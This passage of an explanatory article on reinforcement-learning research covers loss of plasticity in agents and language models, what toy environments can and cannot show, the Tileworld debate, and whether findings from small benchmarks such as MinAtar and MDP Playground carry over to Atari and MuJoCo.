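Ordinary L2 regularisation penalises $\lVert \theta \rVert^2$ instead, which pulls all weights toward zero. In the third experiment, Tang and colleagues tested both, along with four other remedies, in the world with switching rewards:

| Remedy | How it works | Effect on DQN | Effect on PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 Init | Pulls weights toward their initial values | Clear improvement | Prevented the decline |
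| L2 | Pulls weights toward zero | No clear improvement | Largely prevented the decline |
| Shrink & Perturb | Regularly shrinks weights and adds noise | No clear improvement | Largely prevented the decline |
| CReLU | Passes on both the positive and negative parts of a unit's input | Clear improvement | Not tested |
| ReDo | Resets dormant units | Clear improvement | Not tested |
| PT-DQN | Adds a second, slowly changing network | No clear improvement | Not tested |

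Of the three remedies tried on both algorithms, only L2 Init consistently helped both. DQN had little plasticity to regain, and its improvement came mostly from adapting faster after each switch. All the agents, including the unmodified ones, used layer normalisation. This is also a proposed remedy, but it wasn't enough to protect PPO. None of the remedies brought either agent close to the search program's performance.

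### Memory helps more than the remedies

In the fourth experiment, the agents received a little memory. The simplest kind was one extra input, a running average of recent rewards that works like the lever learner's estimate with $\alpha = 0.1$, except that Tang and colleagues also correct for the starting value. A reward's weight in this average falls to about 12 per cent of its initial value after 20 steps, so the agent can't remember the phase for long without eating. While it forages, though, the average indicates whether its current choice of mushroom is bringing good rewards. DQN did as well with this input as with ReDo, the best of the remedies, and at times matched the search program. PPO still deteriorated, but much more slowly.

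The best learner was RTU-PPO, a version of PPO with a recurrent layer. It came very close to the search program, varied little between runs and showed no loss of plasticity. When Tang and colleagues froze its weights halfway through, its performance fell significantly, so it was still using weight changes to adapt, even though its memory had made it less dependent on them. Frozen copies of RTU-PPO and of the two agents with reward averages did better than frozen copies of the other agents.

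A recurrent network helped some algorithms more than others. DRQN, a recurrent version of DQN, beat plain DQN but not DQN with the reward average. Its training carried errors back only 16 steps, a limit similar to the 30-step one that caused the cutoff in bsuite's memory test. Tuning also made DRQN move at random 25 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for DQN, and random moves lower reward in a world full of penalties. RTU-PPO also had a stronger incentive to explore than plain PPO. Because these agents differ in exploration as well as memory, we can't attribute the entire difference in their performance to memory.

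The fifth experiment removes the repetition. Each of four areas has its own species of mushroom, with a random colour and a reward that fluctuates over time. Every 100 steps, a 10-step cue shows which area is currently best. Once the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species dies out and is replaced by one with a new colour and reward.

All the PPO variants levelled off early and improved no further in 10 million steps. RTU-PPO with the reward average did slightly better than the rest, but every learner stayed well below the search programs, based on 30 runs with 95 per cent intervals. Part of that gap is unavoidable because both search programs know the current rewards, although one sees no more of the grid than the learners do. Better foragers also face more change, because eating mushrooms causes species to die out. An agent that eats a mushroom every ten steps causes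 100 extinctions in a run, and one that eats half as often causes 50. The flat curves don't show loss of plasticity in the way that PPO's falling curve did, because these agents may never have learned the task well.

### From small regression tasks to ImageNet

Forager's agents have small networks, as did those in many earlier studies of plasticity. The best-known evidence from larger networks is *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). In one of its tasks, a small network had to predict the output of a larger one while some of the inputs slowly changed. The small network couldn't represent the larger one exactly, so it had to keep adjusting, and its errors eventually grew.

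They then trained networks on a long sequence of tasks drawn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two classes of object apart. Accuracy fell from as high as 89 per cent on early tasks to 77 per cent by the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no nonlinear units. In a third setting, PPO controlled a simulated four-legged ant, and its performance also deteriorated as the friction between the ant's feet and the ground changed from time to time. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units. It maintained accuracy on the ImageNet sequence and, combined with some weight regularisation, also kept the ant learning.

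The ImageNet tasks change abruptly, as do most tests of plasticity. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, suspected that this exaggerates the loss of plasticity. They made the changes gradual, for example by training on a mixture of the old and new tasks and slowly increasing the share of the new. Across four benchmarks, networks then kept their plasticity much longer. Liu and Mou's explanation is that a slight change in the task moves the nearest low point in the network's error only slightly, so training can follow it. An abrupt change may leave the weights in a poor place that training can't escape. Their proof assumes that the error is bowl-shaped around each low point, which need not be true of a real network.

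Two other results suggest that the type of network matters. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reproduces the decline with a feedforward network in regression, classification and value-estimation tasks. A transformer trained on stored past examples showed no decline in any of these tasks and improved as it met more of them. The paper conjectures that the transformer learns new tasks from the examples in its window, so its weights need to change less. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) finds that deep nonlinear networks struggle to keep adapting, while deep linear ones do better as they grow. One possible reason is that a linear unit can't become dormant the way a ReLU can.

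### Do language models lose plasticity?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained each of eight GPT-style transformers, with 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary), on a repeating cycle of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens per language each time. At the end of each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its prediction error fell. They then discarded the copy, so that Vietnamese would still be new to the model at the next test. They also reset the optimiser before each task, so outdated gradient averages can't explain the results.

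Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. At first, the larger models learned it more easily with each cycle, because what they had learned from other languages helped. The 5-million-parameter model reached its best point after 6 language turns and the 314-million-parameter model after 118. A power law summarises the relation between the number of parameters $P$ and the turn $T$ at which the decline begins:

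$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

Doubling the model's size multiplies $T$ by only about 1.8. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula gives 360 turns, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For a model with 8 billion, it gives about 10 trillion tokens, which is less than the 15 trillion used to train Llama-3-8B in 2024. But a model of that size is 25 times as large as the largest in the experiment, and the formula fits only roughly even within the tested range. At 53 million parameters, it predicts that the decline starts at turn 32, but it actually started at turn 54.

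The decline was also small. It took 320 billion tokens of training before the model with 27 million parameters learned Vietnamese less well than it had after the first cycle. Changing which language came just before the test shifted the smaller models' scores by about 2 per cent, enough to obscure the effect in some comparisons. The score is the area under the error curve, so it depends both on how well the model predicts Vietnamese before it starts to learn it and on how fast it improves.

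Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. Abrupt changes therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the 27-million-parameter model started to decline later on the mixture, at 475 billion tokens. The proposed causes didn't consistently match the decline. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, over 95 per cent of units became dormant, but the 12-million-parameter model declined most severely even though its dormant units didn't increase after the fifth cycle. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average size of the weights fell for twelve cycles while learning got worse.

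Evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its initial training on general text. They then fine-tuned each version, training it further on a narrower set of examples so that it would follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the version with 3 trillion tokens of initial training did up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on some general tests, although it had been the better model beforehand. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. This fits the power law, which predicts a decline in a model of that size only after about 9 trillion tokens, but it would also fit if larger models were immune.

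The OLMo-1B result, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count as likely evidence of plasticity loss, may instead show a model that changes too easily. Springer and colleagues found that longer training made the weights more sensitive, so that the same amount of random noise did more damage to what the model already knew. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace this sensitivity to the common practice of reducing the step size toward the end of initial training, which leaves the model at a point where small changes to its weights raise the error steeply. They describe such a model as more prone to learning new things and to forgetting old ones. This would explain its lower scores on general tests after fine-tuning better than its lower score for following instructions, the skill it had just been taught.

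### Is the decline caused by tuning or by a single stream of experience?

Some loss of plasticity may come from how researchers set up training, including their choice of step size. Two studies of language models support this. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the step size constant after a short warm-up in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. These models did better after fine-tuning than models trained with a shrinking step size, even where the shrinking-step models had been better before fine-tuning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that pulling the weights more strongly toward zero during initial training led to larger gains from fine-tuning, and that the settings that looked best after initial training weren't always best after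 fine-tuning.

The same problem could affect the Forager results. Tang and colleagues chose each agent's settings by its performance in the first tenth of the run, which covers only four phases of the switching world. Settings that make PPO learn quickly over four phases may also make it lose plasticity over forty. PPO might have declined less if they had tuned it on the whole run. They reject that approach because an agent that has to learn forever has no complete lifetime to tune on. This is a good reason to tune on the early part when estimating how an agent would perform in use, but the results don't show whether PPO has to lose plasticity in this world or did so because of its settings.

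Learning from a single stream of experience may also make loss of plasticity look worse. PPO usually learns from many copies of an environment at once, and Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues reported in 2025 that collecting data in parallel reduces loss of plasticity. Tang and colleagues think this masks the problem. Recurrent PPO did well in ForageWorld, a richer foraging game, but it trained on many parallel copies of the game, with a training signal that included the agent's exact position.

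In Forager's switching world, the effect of parallel copies would depend on whether they all switched at the same time. If they did, the agent would still face an abrupt change every 250,000 steps, with more varied data in between. If the switches were staggered, every update would mix data from both phases. An agent without memory would then learn that each kind of mushroom loses 5 on average, and would stop eating. It might keep its plasticity, because its weights would no longer have to follow the switches, but it would earn nothing. Parallel copies are a reasonable remedy for an agent that does all its learning in simulation, but a single robot that has to keep learning after it leaves the simulator can't use them, because it has only its own stream of experience.

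## Why are these experiments run on simple agents?

Apart from a few language models, the agents described so far use small networks or plain tables and learned only in a simulated world. Researchers could run many of the same tests on larger systems, but they have practical reasons for keeping the agents simple. This choice also limits what their results can show.

### A best score to compare with

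*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) introduced a program that generates small worlds to a researcher's specifications. The standard world in its experiments has eight actions and eight states, two of which end the episode. A policy without memory or randomness picks one of eight actions in each of the other six states, so there are $8^6$, or 262,144, such policies. A computer can score all of them, or find the best one faster by solving the value equation. The researcher can then calculate any agent's regret relative to the best policy.

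The researcher can also make the world harder by a known amount. If the agent is rewarded only for visiting certain sequences of three different states, there are $6 \times 5 \times 4 = 120$ possible sequences, and a reward density of 0.25 means that 30 of them earn a reward. If the reward also arrives $d$ steps late, the agent needs the last $3+d$ observations and actions to act optimally. The researcher can read the true state from the program and check whether the agent has inferred it.

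None of this is practical in an Atari game, whose 128 bytes of memory allow $2^{1024}$ combinations, or about $10^{308}$. Researchers usually compare agents with human players or with each other. They can tell which agent is better, but not how far it is from the best possible play.

A known answer is also useful for testing research methods. *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) describes a programme in which research teams studied simulated social systems as if they were real. The organisers could check the teams' conclusions about cause and effect against the rules of the simulations.

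### Cost and repetition

A DQN run of 20,000 steps in MDP Playground took an average of 35 seconds on one core of a laptop. An experiment of 50 runs, with ten random seeds for each of five reward delays, took about half an hour. When Rajan and colleagues trained DQN on Atari, a single run took four days of processor time, nearly 10,000 times as long as a run in MDP Playground, and used 64 gigabytes of memory.

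Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, estimated the cost of a whole Atari study. Rainbow is a version of DQN with six improvements, and its developers tested it on 57 games. Training on one game takes about five days on a specialised processor (a GPU), and researchers commonly use at least five runs per game:

$$57 \times 5 \times 5 = 1{,}425 \text{ days} = 34{,}200 \text{ GPU hours}$$

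This leaves out the runs needed to tune the agent and covers only one version of Rainbow, although the original study compared several, so the total was probably higher. One GPU of this kind cost about $6,000, or roughly 20 times the average monthly minimum wage in South America. Obando-Ceron and Castro argue that such costs keep many people out of the field. In their experience, major conferences rarely accept a new method without results on one of the large benchmarks.

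They used four small environments themselves, and the slowest took less than two hours per run on an ordinary processor. They could therefore afford 100 runs for each agent. The benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose that an agent's final score has a standard deviation of 20 points between runs, because of random starting weights and other chance events. The standard error of the average over $n$ runs is

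$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error is 8.9 points for five runs and 2 points for 100. The 95 per cent confidence interval shrinks by a larger factor, from about ±25 points to ±4, because five runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

The difference matters most when researchers compare agents. Suppose one agent's true average score is 10 points higher than another's, and both agents' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points between runs. The standard error of the difference between their measured averages is 12.6 points with five runs each and 2.8 with 100. If the averages follow a bell curve, the worse agent will come out ahead in 21 per cent of the five-run comparisons and about one in 5,000 of the hundred-run comparisons. Wibowo and colleagues compared DQN, PPO and A2C using five runs each.

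### Tracing a result to its cause

In 1988, some researchers thought machine learning could avoid a common problem in psychology, where too many things change at once. Langley (1988), in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, observed that most learning algorithms are too complex for formal analysis, but that researchers can control so many factors that the field is closer to physics and chemistry than to astronomy or sociology. Cohen and Howe (1988), in *How Evaluation Guides AI Research*, wanted evaluations to explain how and why a program works, which a score alone can't do.

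In MDP Playground, Rajan and colleagues varied the share of state sequences that earn a reward and found that the score of one agent, a DQN from bsuite, rose in proportion. The other bsuite agents' scores didn't follow this pattern. When they checked the settings, they found that this DQN kept choosing random actions at a fixed rate, while the others explored less as training went on. That would explain the pattern, since random actions earn more when rewards are common. In an Atari game, the effect of this setting could easily be mistaken for a difference between the algorithms.

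Rajan and colleagues also found a software fault in one version of Ray, a programming library that includes ready-made agents. DQN did well at a task with altered images, but Rainbow, which is DQN with additions, did badly. They tested the additions separately and found the fault in the noisy nets, which make the agent explore by adding noise to the network's layers. They then found the same problem in more complex environments. A researcher who had seen only Rainbow's poor scores might have concluded that its design was unsuitable for images.

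A third case was a surprising result rather than a mistake. Each state appeared to the agent as a picture of a polygon, and the program could shift, resize, rotate or flip the picture at random. Shifting caused the most trouble, which was surprising because the agents used convolutional networks, which are good at recognising a shape wherever it appears. Rajan and colleagues noticed that there were more possible shifts than versions of any other change. When they reduced the number of positions, DQN's performance improved. This is better evidence than the original pattern, because they changed the suspected cause and left the rest of the task alone. They write that in a more complex setting they would easily have put some of these results down to luck.

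Tests in toy worlds find large problems more reliably than small ones. Rajan and colleagues expect toy worlds to be worse than complex ones at revealing finer differences between agents. They also warn against copying an agent's settings from a toy world to a larger one, where the agent may need a bigger network and store of past experience.

### No prior knowledge, and no damage outside the simulation

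A grid agent usually starts with random weights, so the researcher knows where all its knowledge of the task came from. A language model may answer a puzzle correctly because its training text included a discussion of the same puzzle. Newly designed puzzles, like those of Balcells and colleagues, make this unlikely, but training a small agent from scratch can rule it out. The researcher can also learn what a particular experience contributed by training a second agent without it. Doing the same with a large language model could mean repeating most of its training.

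Simple agents also let researchers study harmful behaviour safely. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try bad actions, and in the Tiger problem it can open the tiger's door thousands of times without hurting anyone. Mistakes in real software can do damage. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Oren Etzioni recommended studying "softbots", programs that act in real software environments such as the UNIX operating system. He argued that these experiments are cheap and avoid the problems of vision and movement that dominate work with robots. But a softbot that learned by trying UNIX commands at random could delete somebody's files.

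The safety of a toy experiment depends on the agent as well as the simulation. An agent that can only move north, south, east or west can't affect anything outside its grid, but one that can write and run programs might be able to, even if its assigned task is simulated. This is a good reason to begin with simple agents when studying behavior such as deception or sabotage. It matters much less for a memory test, since forgetting which way to turn would be harmless anyway.

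### What the restriction costs

An agent that starts with no knowledge is easier to study, but it differs from most people and many current AI systems. A person who finds a key and a locked door in an unfamiliar game will probably try the key. A grid agent has to discover the connection by chance, perhaps after thousands of moves. Its learning speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast an agent with prior knowledge would learn. Prior knowledge can also cause mistakes. If the designer makes the key useless, an agent that is sure keys open doors may waste more time than one that knows nothing about keys.

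Simple agents have no language or tools, so they can't read instructions, ask what has changed or write themselves notes. A note saying "turn left" would let an agent with almost no internal memory solve the T-maze. The limits researchers measure in such a maze may therefore disappear when an agent can write notes. But an agent that relies on notes may fail because a note is wrong or out of date, and a memory test without notes can't detect this.

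Toy worlds are also small enough for an agent to memorise. MDP Playground's standard world has only 64 combinations of state and action, and its rules stay fixed during training. The DQN that took 35 seconds to train has two layers of 256 units and roughly 70,000 weights, more than enough to store the best action for every state. A high score therefore doesn't show that it could work out what to do in a new world. To test that, the researcher has to generate worlds that the agent didn't train on.

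The choice of worlds is a further weakness. Coleman, Blair and Clune, in *Automated Generation of Environments to Test the General Learning Capabilities*, point out that designing environments by hand takes a lot of work, may introduce bias and produces too small a sample for general conclusions. More runs can't fix this. Suppose that one agent's average advantage over another varies between worlds with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and that a single comparison within one world has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With $m$ worlds chosen at random and $n$ comparisons in each, the variance of the estimated advantage is

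$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mn}$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 10 points and $\sigma$ is 28 points, where the value of $\sigma$ is about right for two agents that each vary by 20 points between runs. A hundred comparisons in a single world give an estimate that is typically off by 10.4 points. Spreading the same hundred comparisons over 20 worlds reduces this to 3.6 points. When runs take little compute, it is better to use them on new worlds than to repeat the same one.

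But the formula assumes that the worlds are a random sample of those that matter. A designer who chooses 20 worlds that all suit a new method will get a precise answer that is far too favourable. One remedy is to include a world in which the method shouldn't help. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) tested a method for keeping an agent's reasoning consistent in two very different domains, which it says were chosen mainly because agents for them already existed. One was a reduced version of TacAir-Soar, an air-combat simulation that changes unpredictably and hides information from the agent. The other was a world of blocks in which the agent can observe everything and nothing changes by itself. The method was unlikely to help much in the blocks world, so that test measured its overhead when it isn't needed.

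### The dispute over Tileworld

Researchers were already arguing in 1990 about whether such experiments had any value. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented a simulated robot that pushes tiles into holes on a grid that changes unpredictably. Both the robot and the world have many adjustable settings, so an experimenter can change how the robot decides what to think about, or how the world behaves, and see which strategies succeed under which conditions.

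Three years later, Martha Pollack, Steve Hanks and Paul Cohen wrote an article on benchmarks, test beds and controlled experiments for *AI Magazine* (Vol. 14 No. 4, 1993). They agreed that using only a few tasks was a serious drawback of benchmarks, but Hanks was much more sceptical about what experiments like those in Tileworld could achieve. The Tileworld robot has at most four basic actions, has perfect information about the world without using any resources to get it, and doesn't have to consider indirect effects. Its goals are all alike and barely affect one another. Hanks argued that the planning method was practical only because the world was so simple, and that the agents were not significant progress in themselves.

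The results could still be useful if they helped somebody design a more interesting agent. For Hanks, this was arguably the only value an experiment could have. The relationship between agent and world therefore had to hold for agents and worlds other than those tested. A solution found in isolation had to work when the same problem came up in a larger world, and the result had to give some guidance to the designer of a realistic agent. Meeting these conditions depends on whether researchers can study one aspect of the world separately and find principles that still apply once the simplifications are gone.

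Cohen replied in *Ecological Validity* (1995), which takes its title from a similar debate in psychology. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had complained about experiments that flash an image for a tiny fraction of a second, because people never see anything like it in ordinary life. Cohen accepts that controlled experiments can become irrelevant in this way, but he doesn't think they have to. He advises starting with a larger research question, so that the results will interest others asking similar questions. This answers only part of Hanks's objection, because a good question justifies running the experiment but doesn't show that the answer will be the same in a larger world.

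*The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning* takes up Hanks's demands more directly. It describes Design-World, in which two simulated agents with limited working memory discuss how to furnish a house. In the standard task, giving a reason with every proposal didn't help the agents with the least memory, because the reasons displaced other useful information. In a version where the agents had to agree on their reasons, the same strategy helped them a great deal, even when every extra message carried a heavy penalty. An experimenter who used only the standard task would have dismissed a strategy that works well under other conditions.

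The paper answers Hanks by varying the task in this way and checking which results still hold. This is a good test of whether a finding holds across versions of Design-World. To argue that findings apply outside Design-World, the paper relies mainly on the claim that its tasks and agents share important features with others. For instance, it predicts that the strategies would help agents in Phoenix, another simulated world, but it doesn't test this.

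### What a toy result can support

Hanks's criticism damages some conclusions much more than others. A toy experiment may show that something can happen, that a particular mechanism causes it, or how often or how strongly it happens elsewhere, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

One clear case is enough to show that something can happen, provided that it isn't a fluke or a programming error. For example, PPO's falling reward in Forager shows that an agent can become worse at adapting even when the same two sets of rewards keep returning. A simple world helps here because there are fewer places where an error could go unnoticed.

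To show that a mechanism is responsible, researchers have to change the suspected cause and keep everything else the same. Rajan and colleagues did this when they reduced the number of image positions. Osband and colleagues' explanation of the 30-step cutoff in bsuite's memory test still needs this kind of experiment. Even when an experiment confirms a mechanism, other factors in a larger environment may cancel its effect.

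Tileworld's own subject, deciding when to think, illustrates the difference. Suppose that before each move an agent can stop to check whether its plan is still the best one. Let $p$ be the probability that something important has changed, $v$ the reward that the agent saves by noticing, and $c$ the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

$$p\,v > c$$

If the probability of a change, $p$, is 0.1 and the benefit of detecting it, $v$, is 5, each check brings an average benefit of 0.5. In a small grid, where planning is quick, the loss from checking, $c$, might be 0.1, so the agent should check before every move. In a larger world $c$ might be 2, so the rule "always check" would no longer make sense. In both worlds, though, a higher probability of change makes checking more worthwhile. An experimenter could find this relationship by varying $p$ and $c$, whereas testing a single setting would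 reveal only the rule for that setting.

Estimating how often or how strongly an effect occurs elsewhere requires a sample of the relevant agents and worlds. A hundred more runs in Forager would measure PPO's decline there more precisely, but the size of that decline also depends on the network, the rewards and how often the designer switches the rewards. Such choices can even change the direction of an effect. For example, which of the two lever learners had lower regret depended on how often the levers swapped.

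### Does failure in a simple world imply failure in a complex one?

Toy tests can at least rule agents out for a more complex environment if that environment contains the same memory problem and no additional help, and if the agent stays the same. Under those conditions, an agent that can't remember one cue in an empty corridor seems unlikely to manage in a building full of distractions. In practice, any of these conditions may not hold.

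Agents often get help in complex worlds that they don't get in toy worlds. The transformer agent GTrXL, for example, did better in Color-Cubes than in the simpler Endless T-Maze, perhaps because rewards came more regularly in Color-Cubes. An agent with a poor memory may also complete a 3D task by using a visual shortcut that doesn't exist in a bare corridor.

A toy problem can also be harsher than the real one. Liu and Mou's results suggest that a network that loses plasticity when its tasks change abruptly may keep learning in a world that changes slowly.

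Researchers usually change the agent too when they move to a larger environment, choosing a larger network and new settings, so a failure in the toy world may come from settings that nobody would use in the larger one. An algorithm's usefulness can also depend on the environment. Obando-Ceron and Castro found that one of Rainbow's components could make DQN worse in small environments, although it had helped on Atari.

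A failure does refute a sufficiently general claim. If a developer says that an agent can carry any simple cue for 50 steps, a fair failure in bsuite's memory test at that length proves the claim wrong. It doesn't prove that the agent will fail at a particular complex task, but it may be evidence. Suppose that we begin with a 50 per cent chance that the agent will fail there. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the agents that fail the complex task fail the toy test, compared with 20 per cent of those that succeed. After a toy failure, the probability of failure in the complex task is

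$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.82$$

If 60 per cent of the agents that succeed at the complex task also fail the toy test, the probability rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, researchers have to test the same agents on both the toy test and the complex task.

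## Do conclusions about learning algorithms hold in larger environments?

Some researchers have run the same learning algorithms in both small and large environments. Their results show whether an improvement helps in both, whether the better of two algorithms in small environments is still better in large ones, and whether an algorithm needs the same settings in both. Results can transfer in one of these respects but not in another.

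### Rainbow in small environments

Obando-Ceron and Castro wanted to know whether Rainbow's developers would have reached the same conclusions about its six additions to DQN if they had used smaller environments instead of Atari. The additions work as follows:

| Addition | What it does |
|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | Uses one network to choose the best next action and another to estimate its value |
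| Prioritised replay | Trains more often on past steps where the estimate was far off |
| Dueling networks | Estimates how good a state is separately from how much better each action is |
| Multi-step learning | Adds up the rewards of several steps before relying on a stored estimate |
| Distributional learning | Estimates the probabilities of different returns as well as the average |
| Noisy nets | Makes the agent explore by adding noise to the network's layers |

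They added each of these to plain DQN and removed each from the full Rainbow agent. The four control tasks were CartPole, Mountain Car, Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft gently). They first tried 10 runs per agent, but the confidence intervals were too wide to support any conclusion, so they increased this to 100. They also used MinAtar, which recreates five Atari games on a 10-by-10 grid and gives the agent a separate map for each kind of object. Training on one of these games takes 12 to 14 hours on a GPU, so they settled for 10 runs.

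As on Atari, the combined agent was the best overall, and the value of each addition varied from task to task. A laboratory with little computing power could therefore have reached the main conclusion. But the six additions were in Rainbow because they had already looked promising. The comparison includes no ideas that failed on Atari, so it can't show whether the small tasks would have ruled them out.

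Distributional learning did worse than the Atari results suggested. Suppose one action always has a return of 5, while another has a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability. Plain DQN learns the value 5 for both. The distributional agent learns a probability for each of 51 possible returns, but it still picks the action with the higher average, so the extra predictions can help only by changing what the network learns. Adding distributional learning to DQN hurt its performance on Acrobot and on MinAtar's Freeway, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes improved performance on Mountain Car and Seaquest. But in LunarLander, agents seemed to need it.

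The Freeway results also show that the effect of adding a component can depend on the rest of the agent. Distributional learning made plain DQN worse in that game, but it was one of the two most useful parts of Rainbow, so a researcher who tested it only on DQN would have rejected a component that helped the larger agent.

Results also sometimes differed between the control tasks and the MinAtar games. Obando-Ceron and Castro identified the most important addition for each of six agents. It was multi-step learning for all six in the control tasks but for only two in MinAtar. They also tried a version of Rainbow with a newer way of representing the distribution of returns. It did worse than ordinary Rainbow in the control tasks but better in every MinAtar game except Freeway. They suggest that the newer method may work better with convolutional networks, which they used only for MinAtar. If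 so, the difference comes partly from the agent's network and not just from the size of the environment.

### A loss function that also worked on Atari

The comparison also produced a new finding, which they then tested on a large scale. A network such as DQN learns by reducing a loss, a number that grows with the error $x$ between its estimate and the target. DQN usually uses the Huber loss, and the main alternative is the squared error:

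$$L_{\text{squared}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2, \qquad L_{\text{Huber}}(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 & \text{if } |x| \le \delta \\ \delta|x| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\delta = 1$, an error of 5 gives a squared loss of 12.5 and a Huber loss of 4.5. The slopes, which determine how strongly the error changes the weights, are 5 and 1. The Huber loss therefore keeps a few large errors from dominating an update.

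In all nine small environments, DQN did much better with the squared error than with the Huber loss, and sometimes beat the full Rainbow agent. But Obando-Ceron and Castro had trained their agents with the Adam optimiser, while the original DQN used the older RMSProp. They therefore compared both losses with both optimisers, first in the small environments and then on 60 Atari games with five runs each. Adam with the squared error did best in both settings. With RMSProp on Atari, the Huber loss tended to do better, which would explain why DQN's developers chose it.

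The Atari test is strong evidence that the finding carries over, because it covered all four combinations on a large set of games. It required 1,200 runs (four combinations on 60 games, with five runs each), which at about five days per run is 6,000 days of GPU time. Finding a promising combination in the small environments took little compute, but they couldn't replace the larger test. The result may have held partly because Atari experiments usually clip rewards to a narrow range, which already removes many of the large errors that the Huber loss guards against.

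### Adding one difficulty at a time

The Rainbow comparison uses whole games, which differ in many ways at once. MDP Playground, by Rajan and colleagues, lets researchers adjust one difficulty at a time. Besides the reward delays, reward densities and altered images described earlier, the program can add random noise to movements or rewards, include irrelevant features, or change how far apart the states are. It can also add some of these difficulties to Atari games and to MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots, so researchers can check whether the same change has the same effect in a toy world and in a complex one.

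For continuous movement, the toy task is to push an object to a target. The agent earns reward for the distance it moves the object towards the target. In the simplest version, an action $a$ that lasts for a time $\tau$ moves the object from $s$ to

$$s' = s + a\,\tau$$

Suppose the target is 5 units away, actions range from −1 to 1, and an episode lasts 100 steps. With a time step of $\tau = 0.01$, the object can move at most 1 unit per episode. With $\tau = 1$, it can reach the target in five steps. With $\tau = 20$, a single action of 0.25 would reach the target, but an action of 0.30 would overshoot it by 1 unit. The best time step therefore lies between these extremes.

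Rajan and colleagues found that an intermediate time step worked best in the toy task, then varied the time step in three MuJoCo tasks, with five runs for each setting. An intermediate value also worked best in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In some cases, tuning the time step improved performance by as much as 100 per cent over the expert-chosen defaults. The choice of time step mattered less in the toy task and in two simpler robot-arm tasks, Pusher and Reacher.

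The 100 per cent gain probably overestimates what another researcher would achieve. It is one of the larger gains, and picking the best of several values after seeing the results favours values that did well by chance. A longer time step may also change the task, because the robot runs for more simulated time in the same number of steps. The finding that an intermediate value works best is more reliable, because it appeared in both settings and has a simple explanation.

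The results were similar for the action range, which limits how strong an action can be. On Reacher, all three algorithms did best with a quarter of the default range. In the toy task, the best action range was inversely proportional to the time step. This follows from the equation, in which the object can move just as far per step if the designer doubles the range and halves the time step.

### Delayed rewards on four Atari games

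If the program delays rewards by two steps, an agent that earns a reward at step 10 receives it at step 12, after two more actions that had nothing to do with it. A learner that updates one step at a time will give those actions some of the credit. In the toy worlds, DQN, Rainbow and A3C all did worse as the delay grew. A3C's performance declined the most, and Rainbow's declined somewhat less than DQN's.

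On Atari, the effect of added delay depended on the game. It greatly reduced performance in Q\*bert, had a moderate effect in Beam Rider and Space Invaders, and often had no visible effect in Breakout. Rajan and colleagues think that Breakout already has long delays between the actions that earn a reward and the reward itself, while Q\*bert has the shortest delays of the four games. Adding 8 steps to a 2-step delay makes it five times as long, but adding 8 steps to a 40-step delay makes it only 20 per cent longer.

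This explanation is plausible, but the researchers came up with it by watching the games after they had seen the results. They could test it in a toy world by starting with a delay of 40 steps and checking whether adding 8 more still hurts performance much. If it does, something else must protect agents in Breakout from the added delay.

The effects of noise in the agents' movements were also similar in the toy worlds and Atari games, though less obviously. Noise usually made performance worse, but a little helped in some Atari games. In the toy worlds, A3C sometimes did better in tests without noise if it had trained with noise. This is probably because these agents explored too little, and the noise pushed them into states they wouldn't otherwise have reached.

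### What a rank correlation can measure

Rajan and colleagues summarised the match between toy and complex environments with Spearman's rank correlation. For each algorithm, they ranked the settings of a difficulty by how well the algorithm performed, once in the toy world and once in the complex one. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of setting $i$, and there are $n$ settings without ties, the correlation is

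$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. With five settings, swapping two neighbours in one ranking reduces the correlation to 0.9.

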